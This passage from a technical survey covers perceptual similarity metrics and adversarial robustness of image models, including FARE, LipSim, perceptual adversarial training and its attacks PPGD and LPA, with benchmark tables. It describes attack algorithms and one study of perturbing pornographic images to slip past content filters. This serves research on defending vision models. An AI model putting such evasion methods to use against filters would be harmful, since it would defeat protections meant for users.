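| The same CLIP after TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 79.7% | 74.1% | 29.2% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO after FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Fine-tuning the encoders was clearly the most effective repair on NIGHTS. On BAPPS, an attacker could still make even the fine-tuned metrics misjudge most groups, probably because the two versions in a BAPPS group are often almost equally far from the original, so a small push reverses their order. NIGHTS contains only clear-cut choices. The BAPPS result is more worrying for a definition of robustness, because perturbation sets also depend on small differences between versions of one image.

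Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. In the LipSim paper, with a per-pixel limit of 0.03, LipSim's agreement on NIGHTS was 75.3 per cent under ordinary projected gradient descent but 15.2 per cent under APGD, a variant that adjusts its own step size. Croce and colleagues used APGD and found that neither more steps nor a gradient-free attack lowered their own figures much.

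In an attack on pornography filters built on these metrics, the attacker knew the network but not the labelled collection, and changed pornographic pictures by up to 8/255 to make them pass as harmless. The filter using ordinary CLIP still caught 4.2 per cent of them, and the one using DreamSim caught 5.4 per cent. The filters using more robustptions caught more: 26.2 per cent with LipSim, 35.2 per cent with R-LPIPS, and 75.0 per cent with a version of CLIP trained with FARE.

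### Why did agreement with people improve?

Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy, and Croce and colleagues found that it did when they used the encoders as classifiers. After FARE, the ImageNet accuracy of the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP fell from 66.1 to 55.4 per cent, and its average accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 70.4 to 53.8 per cent. But its agreement with human judgments of similarity rose by 6 points on NIGHTS and 5 on BAPPS.

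These results are compatible because different features are useful for the two tasks. A classifier benefits from any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to see. In a perceptual metric, those faint patterns add differences that people would ignore. Training against small perturbations suppresses them, which hurts the classifier but helps the metric. Croce and colleagues add that robust networks, like people, rely more on shape and less on texture.

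Extra training on ImageNet photographs can't explain the improvement from FARE. The encoder φ begins as a copy of φ_orig, so without perturbations the FARE loss would be zero from the start. Everything φ learned during fine-tuning therefore came from the perturbations. This argument doesn't apply to TeCoA, which also learns from labels.

The benefit has limits. DINO already agreed with people on 90.2 per cent of NIGHTS groups and gained less than a point. After fine-tuning on NIGHTS, ordinary CLIP scored 94.8 per cent there and robust CLIP 95.3 per cent, so fine-tuning on human judgements can provide most of what robustness added on that dataset. LipSim scored about 11 points lower than DreamSim, the metric it imitates, possibly because its simpler network can't reproduce all of DreamSim's features. In a test that labelled photographs from ten ImageNet classes by their nearest neighbours,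 LipSim was right 85.3 per cent of the time and DreamSim 99.0 per cent.

### The pixel ball returns

All three repairs use a pixel norm to define the changes that a metric should ignore. This looks circular, since perceptual metrics are meant to replace pixel norms. With LipSim, the dependence is exact. Because its features have length 1 and change no faster than the pixels,

d(x, x′) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² ≤ ½ ‖x − x′‖²

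A LipSim perturbation set with a limit of 0.02 therefore contains the whole L2 pixel ball of radius 0.2, whatever the images in that ball look like.

The best reply is that using a very small pixel ball assumes much less than using a pixel norm as a general measure of similarity. It assumes only that people can't see any change inside the ball, not that the ball contains every invisible change. A metric that jumps inside the ball is therefore wrong, and removing such jumps brings it closer to human perception without new human judgements.

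Whether the reply works depends on the radius. R-LPIPS trains with changes of up to 8/255. At that limit, Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that people no longer assigned to the original class. The limit of 4/255 is safer, although faint noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage. The L2 limit of 3, which Croce and colleagues used only for testing, is large enough to turn three white pixels black, while LipSim's certified radii are too small to turn even one white pixel black.

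A safe ball doesn't rule out errors on changes that lie far outside it, even when people barely notice them. One example is the 15-pixel shift at the threshold of visibility in the study by Daudén-Oliver and colleagues. Ghildyal and Liu's warped images are only a mild test of this, because the two researchers discarded warps that changed the pixel values by more than about 3 shades on average. Their single-pixel changes, however, can be many times larger than a per-pixel limit of 4/255.

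The other error is to place different images close together. Other parts of the training have to prevent this, such as FARE's requirement to match the original features or LipSim's fine-tuning on human choices, because stability inside small balls does not.

Some evidence suggests that hardening helps here as well. Croce and colleagues started from a noisy grey image and changed it until its features matched those of a photograph. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP, but with the robust versions it showed the photograph's subject, colours and sometimes even small lettering. Different starting points mainly led to shifted or mirrored copies. Ordinary CLIP gave its own noise images a similarity of 0.99 to the photographs they were meant to match, while CLIP trained with FARE gave the same images 0.34. Training on a small pixel ball thus changed how the metric judged images far outside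 it, but is not guaranteed to do so for every image.

### Measuring a generator's codes with robust features

A robust feature metric can also correct the uneven scale of a generator's codes. Arvanitidis and colleagues measured each small step in the code by how much it changed the decoded image's pixels. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the step by how much it changes the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. This combines the two strategies by searching among a generator's codes and measuring distance with features chosen to match human perception.

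With g for the generator, h_k for the features of layer k, J for the Jacobian of each map and w_k for a weight that stops large layers from dominating, the squared length of a small step Δz is

Δzᵀ J_gᵀ ( Σ_k w_k J_{h_k}ᵀ J_{h_k} ) J_g Δz ≈ Σ_k w_k ‖h_k(g(z + Δz)) − h_k(g(z))‖²

The right-hand side can be computed from the features of two generated images, without Jacobians. To find the shortest path between two codes, Zaher and colleagues place a series of codes between them and minimise the sum of the squared step lengths. Squaring favours even steps, because two steps of length 2 give a sum of 8, while steps of 1 and 3 give 10.

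They use these paths to explain classifiers, by showing what would have to change in a picture of a cat for a classifier to label it "dog". The search first finds a short path from the cat to a real picture of a dog. It then frees the dog end of the path and moves it back towards the cat, while a growing penalty keeps the classifier's label at "dog". The result should be a dog that looks similar to the cat and has the same pose.

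In a comparison of paths between the same pictures, straight lines through the code space and paths based on pixel distance produced blurred mixtures of two animals at the halfway point. Paths based on features from an ordinary ResNet-50 were better, but had fading and sudden changes of class. Paths based on the robust features had smooth transitions. These results were judged by eye, without a participant study.

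They also measured how far the final images were from the originals, using a second robust network that was not involved in the search. On animal pictures, the average distance was 0.31 for their method, 1.75 for a search based on ordinary classifier features and 1.85 for one based on pixels. Part of this gap may arise because the other searches started from the original picture and had no picture of a real dog as a target. A fourth method, which penalised pixel distance directly, produced images closer to the originals in L2, but these fooled the classifier without showing the new animal.

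This method still relies on a pixel ball, because its ResNet-50 was trained to withstand L2 changes of up to 3. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that the distances may lose their meaning where the network is unreliable. Adding up small steps helps, since the network only has to be reliable near each picture on the path. But they typically use ten steps, and a tenth of the way from a cat to a dog is probably an L2 change much larger than 3.

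The same path length could define a perturbation set that contains every generated image within a given distance of the original. Like other decoded sets, it would leave out anything the generator can't produce. Searching it during adversarial training would also be slow if each search took as long as these explanations, which required 3.4 minutes per picture on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

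## What does training against a perceptual metric achieve?

A perceptual metric can replace the pixel norm in the adversarial training objective. Laidlaw and colleagues call this perceptual adversarial training (PAT). The perturbation set contains every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is the square-root form of LPIPS with every channel weight set to 1, so the method needs no human judgements. The perturbation set is the only change from ordinary adversarial training, but this change makes the inner search much harder.

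### Searching inside an LPIPS ball

Projected gradient descent has to move an image back into the perturbation set when a step takes it outside. For an L-infinity ball, it can clip each pixel, and for an L2 ball, it can shrink the whole perturbation. An LPIPS ball has no such formula because its boundary depends on a neural network and can have dents and folds, so finding the nearest allowed image is a separate optimisation problem.

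Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximations. One searches along the straight line between the original and the altered image for the point where the distance equals ε, halving the interval ten times. The other, based on Newton's method, repeatedly changes the image in the direction that reduces its distance from the original fastest, and usually needs two or three steps. An attack on one PAT model reduced its accuracy to 45.2 per cent with the first method and 28.7 per cent with the second.

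That attack, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), also has to choose its steps differently. With J for the Jacobian of the LPIPS features and g for the gradient of the loss, it looks for the step δ that raises the loss most for a feature change of at most η:

maximise gᵀδ subject to ‖Jδ‖ ≤ η

The solution is

δ = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / ‖J(JᵀJ)⁻¹g‖

The earlier feature map has features 10a and 0.1b. If the loss rises by 1 per unit of either input, a step along the gradient that changes the features by 1 changes a and b by 0.1 each and raises the loss by 0.2. For the same feature change, the PPGD step changes a by 0.001 and b by 10, which raises the loss by about 10. Nearly all of the PPGD step is in b because changing b has little effect on the feature distance.

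For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, JᵀJ has more than 22 billion entries, which makes it too large to compute and invert. The attack instead solves JᵀJδ = g approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess in rounds and needs only the product of JᵀJ and one vector per round. Five rounds are enough in practice.

The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), lets the image leave the ball but subtracts a penalty from the attack's objective when it does. This is the penalty on the distance between codes described earlier, with weight λ. LPA starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after each search that ends outside the ball, for up to five searches. A final projection brings the image back if it is still outside.

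Both attacks are too slow to run on every training image, so PAT uses a faster version called Fast-LPA. It runs one ten-step search, raising λ from 1 to 10 along the way, and skips the projection, so some training images lie outside the limit. The search takes 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with 10 of each for a pixel attack. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

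### Whose features set the limit?

In self-bounded PAT, the classifier being trained supplies the features for LPIPS, so the metric changes during training, as it does in Volpi and colleagues' method. In externally bounded PAT, a separate network with fixed weights supplies the features, which increases the computation for a ten-step search to 31 forward and 21 backward passes.

Measuring perturbations with a model's own features can overstate its robustness. On ImageNet-100, a self-bounded PAT model kept 39.6 per cent accuracy under LPA when perturbations were limited to a distance of 0.25 in its own features, but 2.4 per cent when they were limited to 0.5 in AlexNet's features. The two limits are roughly comparable because AlexNet distances tend to be about twice as large. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used AlexNet for all their main tests, whichever network they had used to limit perturbations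 in training.

### How visible are the perturbations?

To check the metric against human perception, Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of images, each made up of an ImageNet-100 photograph and an altered copy. Participants took the same-or-different test described earlier for LPIPS. They called 4.1 per cent of identical pairs "different", a baseline error rate.

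The study covered PPGD, LPA and five other attacks, each at three strengths. The other five were an L-infinity attack; an L2 attack; a JPEG attack, which alters the frequency values that JPEG compression stores; a spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly; and a recolouring attack. The table gives results for the middle strength. The last column shows how often each attack fooled a classifier trained to resist it.

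| Attack | Pairs called "different" | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 11% | 44% |
| L2, 4.7 | 12% | 59% |
| JPEG | 16% | 25% |
| Spatial | 17% | 35% |
| Recolouring | 42% | 31% |
| PPGD, LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 69% |
| LPA, LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98% |

Across attacks, the average AlexNet-based LPIPS distance of an attack's images correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. LPIPS computed from an untrained network also did better than L2. This is good evidence that LPIPS puts different kinds of perturbation on a common scale. It is weaker evidence about single images, because averaging over an attack hides cases where LPIPS doesn't match people's judgments.

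The two perceptual attacks, PPGD and LPA, had the same limit of 0.5, but people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD may have stayed further below the limit, or LPA, the stronger search, may have found more of the changes that LPIPS underrates.

### Results on photographs

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in several ways and tested them on ImageNet-100 with the attacks at their middle strengths. "All five" is the share of test images on which a model withstood all five non-perceptual attacks. With ordinary training, the network classified 89.1 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but withstood the recolouring attack on only 2.4 per cent of images and the other attacks on practically none.

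| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| One of the five, at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PAT, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
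| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

PAT was not trained on any of the five attacks, but its best model withstood all of them on 32.5 per cent of images, compared with 12.3 per cent for L2 training. The gain came from the spatial and recolouring attacks. Against the other three, PAT was about as good as L2 training or slightly worse. The AlexNet version of PAT is the fairest to compare with the L2 model, because the two were almost equally accurate on unaltered images. It withstood all five attacks on twice as many images as the L2 model.

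Training made the self-bounded model much harder to fool with familiar kinds of attack, but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 16.5 points. LPA still fooled it on nearly every image while staying within the LPIPS limit used for testing.

PAT also helped against random corruptions such as blur and fog. On ImageNet-100, the accuracy lost to corruption, as a fraction of the accuracy AlexNet loses, was 0.37 for self-bounded PAT, 0.41 for L2 training and 0.55 for ordinary training.

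On CIFAR-10, where the combined test left out the JPEG attack, PAT faced stronger competition:

| Training | Unaltered images | All four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| All four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| All four attacks, highest loss | 84.0% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Manifold regularisation | 72.1% | 21.2% | 9.1% |
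| PAT, own features | 82.4% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Training on whichever of the four attacks caused the highest loss did almost as well as self-bounded PAT, but it took four times as long and required knowing the attacks beforehand. Manifold regularisation penalises differences between a network's activation patterns, without an adversarial search. Under LPA, it came close to the AlexNet version of PAT at about the same ordinary accuracy.

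These results date from 2020. The self-bounded model withstood L-infinity attacks of 8/255 on 30.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues' pixel-trained model reached 73.7 per cent with far more computation. The tables are useful for comparing training methods on equal terms, but they don't show what either kind of training can achieve today.

The visibility study also used only ImageNet-100 photographs. Nobody checked whether CIFAR-10 images at an AlexNet distance of 1, the limit used for the last row, still show their original class. If some do not, PAT trained the model to give wrong answers for them, which could partly explain the model's low ordinary accuracy.

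### Attacks that nobody trained on

A defence can do well on a few chosen attacks and badly on others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had already built a benchmark for this problem, ImageNet-UA, which reserves six attacks for testing, including adversarial fog, adversarial snow and a warping attack called Elastic. A model's score on each attack is its accuracy under that attack as a percentage of the accuracy achieved by training against it.

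Making the L-infinity ball larger during training helped only up to a point. The average score on the six attacks rose from 14.0 without adversarial training to 42.3 with a limit of 4/255, then fell to 31.8 at 32/255. Over the same range, the score on L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. L2 training did better on the six attacks, with a best score of 50.7.

In the 2023 revision of their 2019 paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues released 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and chose eight for the main benchmark. On 100 classes of ImageNet, PAT's average accuracy under these eight attacks was 26.2 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent for the best pixel-norm training. This lead is much smaller than the one in the 2020 tests, but the two measures differ. The average gives a model partial credit for resisting some of the attacks, whereas the 2020 test required it to resist all of them on the same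 image.

Methods without a perceptual metric made gains of similar size or larger. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training at 8/255 scored 41.4 per cent, and adding PixMix, which blends training images with patterned pictures, raised this to 47.4. On the full ImageNet, DINOv2, a large network that learned from unlabelled images without adversarial training, scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 13.9 for the best L2-trained ResNet-50. DINOv2 is much larger than the ResNet-50, so the comparison is weak evidence about adversarial training itself, but it shows that a network can gain this kind of robustness without such training.

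Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of PAT in *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and divided each model's accuracy by that of a small network trained on the same attack. PAT's rank depended on how they combined each model's 180 results.

By average score, the top three models were two that learn to generate useful noise and one trained on L2 perturbations with a million extra synthetic images. Two PAT models and manifold regularisation came fourth to sixth. Those three led on the worst single attack, but scored only 2.5 to 3.3 out of 100. All 16 models did worse than random guessing on their worst attack.

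The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the metric. The two models with the highest average scores used extra data and a different architecture, and PAT had an advantage because one of the nine attack types was based on LPIPS. When Dai and colleagues gave PAT a million synthetic images too, its average score reached 69.1, above the leaderboard's best of 67.8, but its worst-case score didn't improve. They used weaker pixel attacks for this test, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.

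Longer PAT training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, and only Elastic attacks caused the drop. Elastic and spatial attacks were generally the hardest for all the defences. LPIPS may measure warps like these poorly, since it compares features at the same position in both images.

### Adding the metric to other methods

A perceptual metric can also select perturbations inside a pixel ball. Addepalli and colleagues used one to pick out the harmless changes within 16/255 on CIFAR-10. In alternate training steps, they searched for images that raise the classifier's loss while staying close to the original in LPIPS:

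maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x′) subject to ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε

The ideal λ is the smallest one for which most of the resulting images keep their class. The model then learns to give these images the same predictions as the originals. The remaining steps have no LPIPS term and allow the shift in prediction described earlier. The method outperformed existing defences at both 8/255 and 16/255.

The choice of network behind the metric mattered. AlexNet-based LPIPS, which tracked visibility best in the 2020 study, could not separate images that had kept their class from those that had changed it, while LPIPS based on an adversarially trained network could. A metric can therefore track how visible a change is without detecting whether the class has changed, which is what determines the correct label when assessing robustness.

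Another extension combines a perceptual metric on the inputs with smoothness in feature space. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a model trained on a perturbation set S that later faces a larger set T. They define the variation V(h, T) of the model's features h as the largest feature distance between any two images in the set T(x), averaged over examples x. If the classifier on top of the features changes by at most σ per unit of feature distance, and the loss by at most ρ per unit of output, then

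average worst-case loss on T − average worst-case loss on S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

This is because the worst images in S(x) and T(x) both belong to T(x), so the distance between their features is at most the variation. With ρσ = 2 and a variation of 0.3, the loss can rise by at most 0.6.

Nobody can measure V(h, T) when T is unknown, so the method penalizes V(h, S) and assumes that small variation over S implies fairly small variation over T. This assumption is plausible when T contains stronger versions of the changes in S, but much less plausible when T contains new kinds of changes.

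Adding the penalty to PAT improved robust accuracy against LPIPS attacks by 21 per cent. It also raised PAT's score in Kaufmann and colleagues' test from 26.2 to 29.5 per cent, but improved its result in MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking only from 3.0 to 3.3.

### Can one model resist pixel changes and visible ones?

Widening the perturbation set may create a trade-off that no metric can remove. Xie, He and Fang (2026) argue in *TaFD* that robustness to pixel noise conflicts with robustness to colour changes. For small perturbations, the increase in loss from pixel noise is proportional to the length of the loss gradient g, while the increase from recolouring depends only on the part of g that lies along the directions in which colours can change. A model that ignores colour has no gradient in those directions, but it still needs enough gradient along some other direction to tell the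 classes apart.

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), the first coordinate is the colour direction, and gᵀu must be at least 1. The shortest gradient g that satisfies this is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1. If the model has to ignore colour, the shortest is (0, 1.25), so pixel noise has a 25 per cent larger effect. The argument assumes that the required value of gᵀu stays the same when the model stops using colour, and it covers only small perturbations. It shows why a conflict can occur, but not how large it is in a real network.

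PAT's results fit this argument. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version had an accuracy of 28.7 per cent under L-infinity attacks and 64.5 per cent under spatial attacks, compared with 49.0 and 4.8 per cent for L-infinity training.

Xie and colleagues group PAT with methods that widen the range of training attacks without addressing the conflict. Their own method sends different attacks through different parts of the network. Pixel noise mostly adds fine detail, while recolouring mostly makes broad, smooth changes, so a small classifier can use the image's frequencies to predict the type of attack.

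On CIFAR-100, the new method averaged 31.9 per cent accuracy over two pixel attacks and five colour attacks, and the next best method averaged 25.6 per cent. A method designed for several pixel norms did better than the new method under an L-infinity attack, with 25.5 per cent against 13.6, but much worse under one of the colour attacks, with 2.9 per cent against 37.4. In a second test with spatial and on-manifold attacks, the new method averaged 28.8 per cent and the next best method 23.1.

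The method trained on the same types of attack used to test it, so these results don't measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. Xie and colleagues also left PAT out of the comparison. An average can hide failures that a test requiring resistance to every attack would reveal.

### A more faithful metric or a wider set of perturbations?

PAT might work because LPIPS resembles human perception, or because an LPIPS ball contains more kinds of perturbation than a pixel ball. Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS attack was the strongest in the 2020 tests and that its perturbation set contains much of the other attacks' sets. This would mean that PAT already covered much of the spatial and recolouring attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' own comparison supports this explanation, since LPA could fool a model on nearly every image that an L2 or spatial attack could.

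Several of their experiments changed the size of the set and kept the metric the same:

| PAT on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Own features, 0.5, no projection | 82.4% | 21.9% |
| Own features, 0.5, with projection | 83.9% | 5.8% |
| Own features, 0.4, no projection | 84.1% | 4.9% |
| AlexNet features, 0.7 | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| AlexNet features, 1.0 | 71.6% | 27.8% |

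Self-bounded PAT lost most of its robustness when the training images had to stay inside the stated limit. Lowering the limit to 0.4 had nearly the same effect, so omitting the projection that enforces the limit seems to have helped by allowing larger perturbations.

Perturbation size also explains why the AlexNet version of PAT resisted the spatial attack better than a model trained on that attack. On CIFAR-10, PAT resisted it on 64.5 per cent of images and the spatially trained model on 53.9 per cent. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the size limit in the spatial training, the latter figure rose to 76.1 per cent.

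But a larger set isn't enough if it grows in the wrong directions. The model with doubled spatial training withstood L-infinity attacks on only 0.2 per cent of images, and Kang and colleagues' largest L-infinity balls made models less robust to unforeseen attacks. LPIPS avoids this because it gives similar distances to different attacks that are about equally visible, so a moderate limit can cover all of them. A pixel-norm limit would have to be huge to include the spatial and recolouring attacks. This part of the gain does depend on the metric at least roughly resembling human perception.

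There is little sign that matching people's judgements more closely helps further. AlexNet's features matched them best, and those of a ResNet-50 with ordinary training matched them slightly less well. Yet on ImageNet-100, a ResNet-50 trained on perturbations bounded by its own features beat one trained on perturbations bounded by AlexNet's, by 32.5 to 25.5 per cent. That comparison is imperfect too, because the same limit doesn't allow equally large sets of perturbations in both networks, and a classifier's features change as it trains.

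A cleaner experiment would train one architecture with several fixed metrics that differ in how well they match human perception. LPIPS from an untrained network could be the weak metric, and Croce and colleagues' adversarially robust versions of CLIP could be the strong ones. Each metric's distance limit would have to allow the same share of a fixed collection of spatial, colour and pixel changes. If the better metrics still produced more robust models, or equally robust ones with higher accuracy on unaltered images, the advantage would have to come from their match with human perception.

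## What data does each strategy need?

A pixel norm is a formula, so it needs no training data. Every learned distance depends on examples, and some kinds are much harder to collect than others. In *MedVAE*, Varma, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on 1,052,730 medical images without using any diagnoses.

| Distance | Data it learns from | Typical quantity | What a new domain requires |
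|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel norm | None | None | A new limit ε |
| Code of an autoencoder | Unlabelled images from the domain | About a million medical images (Varma and colleagues) | New images |
| Features of a classifier | Images with class labels | 1.3 million photographs (ImageNet) | New images and labels |
| Codes of a conditional generator | Pairs of clean and perturbed images | About 1,000 scenes, each in 25 lighting conditions (Wong and Kolter) | New pairs for each kind of perturbation |
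| Features of a pretrained encoder | A very large general collection | About two billion captioned images (CLIP) | Nothing, if the features suit the new images |
| Perceptual metric fitted to people | A trained network and human judgements | 151,400 training examples judged twice each (LPIPS), or about 20,000 groups of pictures (DreamSim) | New judgements, possibly from experts |

Many methods need more than one kind of data. Stutz and colleagues needed class labels to train a separate decoder on the images of each class. Varma and colleagues used no labels directly, but they refined their codes with BiomedCLIP, a network already trained on medical images and text.

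Someone also has to choose which changes count as harmless when creating the pairs. The difficulty of creating them depends on the change. Software can add fog to any number of photographs, whereas pairs with real lighting changes require a camera that stays in place while the light moves.

### How much do human judgements add?

LPIPS works without human judgements if every channel has the same weight, so it is easy to measure how much the judgements help. Zhang and colleagues also tested networks with less training, or none. The table shows how often each kind of network agreed with people. The middle column is the fairer test of how much the judgements help, because two of the six test sets contain the same kinds of damage as the training examples.

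| Features | Output of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| L2 on pixels, for comparison | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| Untrained network | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| Filters found by clustering unlabelled images | 62.5% | 66.6% |
| Four networks trained without class labels | 63.6–64.4% | 67.2–68.4% |
| Three classifiers | 62.6–65.0% | 67.0–68.9% |
| The classifiers with learned weights | 64.1–65.3% | 69.2–70.0% |
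| The classifiers, wholly retrained on judgements | 64.0–64.5% | 69.6–69.8% |
| The same designs, trained only on judgements | 64.3–65.2% | 69.2–70.2% |

Unlabelled data provided most of the improvement over L2. On the output of real programs, the best network trained without labels came within 0.6 points of the best classifier. Learning weights from human judgements added 0.3 points for AlexNet, 1.1 for SqueezeNet and 1.5 for VGG. Retraining the whole network did no better than learning only these weights for any of the three.

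The networks in the last row started from random weights and used no class labels, yet they did about as well as networks first trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs. They were trained on about 300,000 human judgements, which would take roughly 250 hours to make at three seconds each. Human judgements can therefore replace class labels, although they add little to a network already trained on labels.

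More judgements of the same kind would probably not help much. On the kinds of damage seen in training, the retrained VGG reached 81.4 per cent, close to the human score of 82.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their training set was nearly large enough for those kinds of damage. There is more room for improvement on the output of real programs, where people scored 69.5 per cent, but this may require judgements on other kinds of change.

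Human judgements seem to add more to recent encoders. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned one version of CLIP on the human choices in NIGHTS, and separately with FARE, which uses perturbed photographs and no human judgements:

| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | NIGHTS | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned on human choices | 94.8% | 72.2% |
| After FARE | 91.1% | 74.1% |
| After FARE, then human choices | 95.3% | 75.1% |

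The 9.7-point gain on NIGHTS came from training and testing on pictures from the same generator, filtered in the same way. On BAPPS, which contains different pictures, training on human choices added 3.1 points and FARE added 5.0. So for small changes to an image, training for stability under pixel perturbations helped more than training on 20,000 groups of human choices did.

Setting the limit ε requires separate judgements, but far fewer than training a metric does, because they determine only one number. Laidlaw and colleagues' visibility study used about 14,000 judgements.

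### Do better classifiers give better distances?

If better classifiers also gave better distance metrics, anyone who wanted a better metric could collect more labels and train a stronger classifier. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this link. Among networks built like AlexNet, agreement with people correlated at 0.64 with performance on a separate classification task.

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found that perceptual similarity scores rise with classification accuracy among weaker classifiers but fall among stronger ones. They trained 722 networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches. ResNet-18 classified 52.0 per cent of the photographs correctly and scored 68.5 per cent on BAPPS, while EfficientNet-B5 classified 66.3 per cent correctly and scored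 67.2 per cent. Both scored below the older AlexNet on BAPPS. The best metrics came from networks that classified 20 to 40 per cent of the photographs correctly.

Making a network shallower or narrower, stopping its training early, or penalising large weights more heavily tended to improve its agreement with people. The best result, 70.2 per cent, came from shallow ResNets trained for only a few passes through ImageNet. This equals the best score of the networks trained directly on human judgements. But Kumar and colleagues needed the BAPPS judgements to identify the best networks, so the method still requires some human data.

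It is unclear why better classifiers make worse metrics. Kumar and colleagues checked whether the worse metrics were less sensitive to distortions or relied more on fine detail, and neither explained the pattern. They shortened training but kept the dataset the same size, so their results don't show that a good metric needs fewer labelled images.

### Two kinds of smoothness from the same unlabelled images

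In semi-supervised learning, only a few training images have labels. Requiring a model to be smooth around the unlabelled images can spread the known labels to similar images. Two methods from 2017 and 2018 did this with the same data, one with only a pixel norm and the other with help from an autoencoder.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, add a penalty for the largest change in the model's prediction within an L2 ball:

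R(x) = max { D(p(x), p(x + r)) : ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε }

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the model currently predicts, and D is the KL divergence between two such lists. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the penalty applies to unlabelled images too. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus the average of R over all images.

An ordinary gradient search can't start at r = 0, because D is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. For small r, D is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the worst direction is the one that H stretches most. To find it, Miyato and colleagues start with a random direction, multiply it by H and rescale the result to length 1. If H stretches the first coordinate by 9 and the second by 1, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes about (0.99, 0.15) after one round. They never compute H, because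 one gradient taken a tiny step away from x gives the product. One round was enough in their experiments.

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, a small network had an error of 14.87 per cent when the search chose r for this penalty and 18.56 per cent when r was random.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning*, object that an L2 ball treats all directions alike. In a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, the nearest photograph of another class was usually about as close as the nearest one of the same class, or closer. A model that is smooth throughout a ball large enough to contain both neighbours would have to give them the same answer. The objection is weaker if the ball is too small to reach either.

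Their method splits the penalty in two. They first train a variational autoencoder on the images. With J for the decoder's Jacobian, a small code change η alters the image by about Jη, and such changes are the directions along the data. The two penalties are:

R_tangent(x) = max { D(p(x), p(x + r)) : r = Jη for some η, ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε₁ }

R_normal(x) = max { D(p(x), p(x + r)) : r at right angles to every Jη, ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε₂ }

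The tangent perturbation makes the model smooth along the data, and the normal perturbation, r, makes it resist noise that pushes an image off the data. Keeping r perpendicular to every tangent direction would take too much computation, so Yu and colleagues only discourage it from pointing in the one tangent direction they have already found. The normal perturbation can therefore still contain other changes along the data.

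Both penalties use the autoencoder to determine the directions of perturbations and L2 distance on pixels to limit their size. The experiment therefore tests whether codes are a useful way to divide up an L2 ball in pixel space, but doesn't test a distance between codes.

The table gives error rates on ordinary test images. All the methods also included a term that rewards confident predictions.

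| Dataset and number of labels | Pixel ball alone | Split with an autoencoder | Split with a localized GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 100 | 27.69% | 23.35% | 23.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 200 | 20.85% | 17.23% | 18.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,000 | 14.51% | 12.86% | 13.52% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 4.28% | 3.80% | 4.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 13.15% | 12.06% | 12.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000, with shifted and mirrored copies | 10.55% | 8.85% | not reported |

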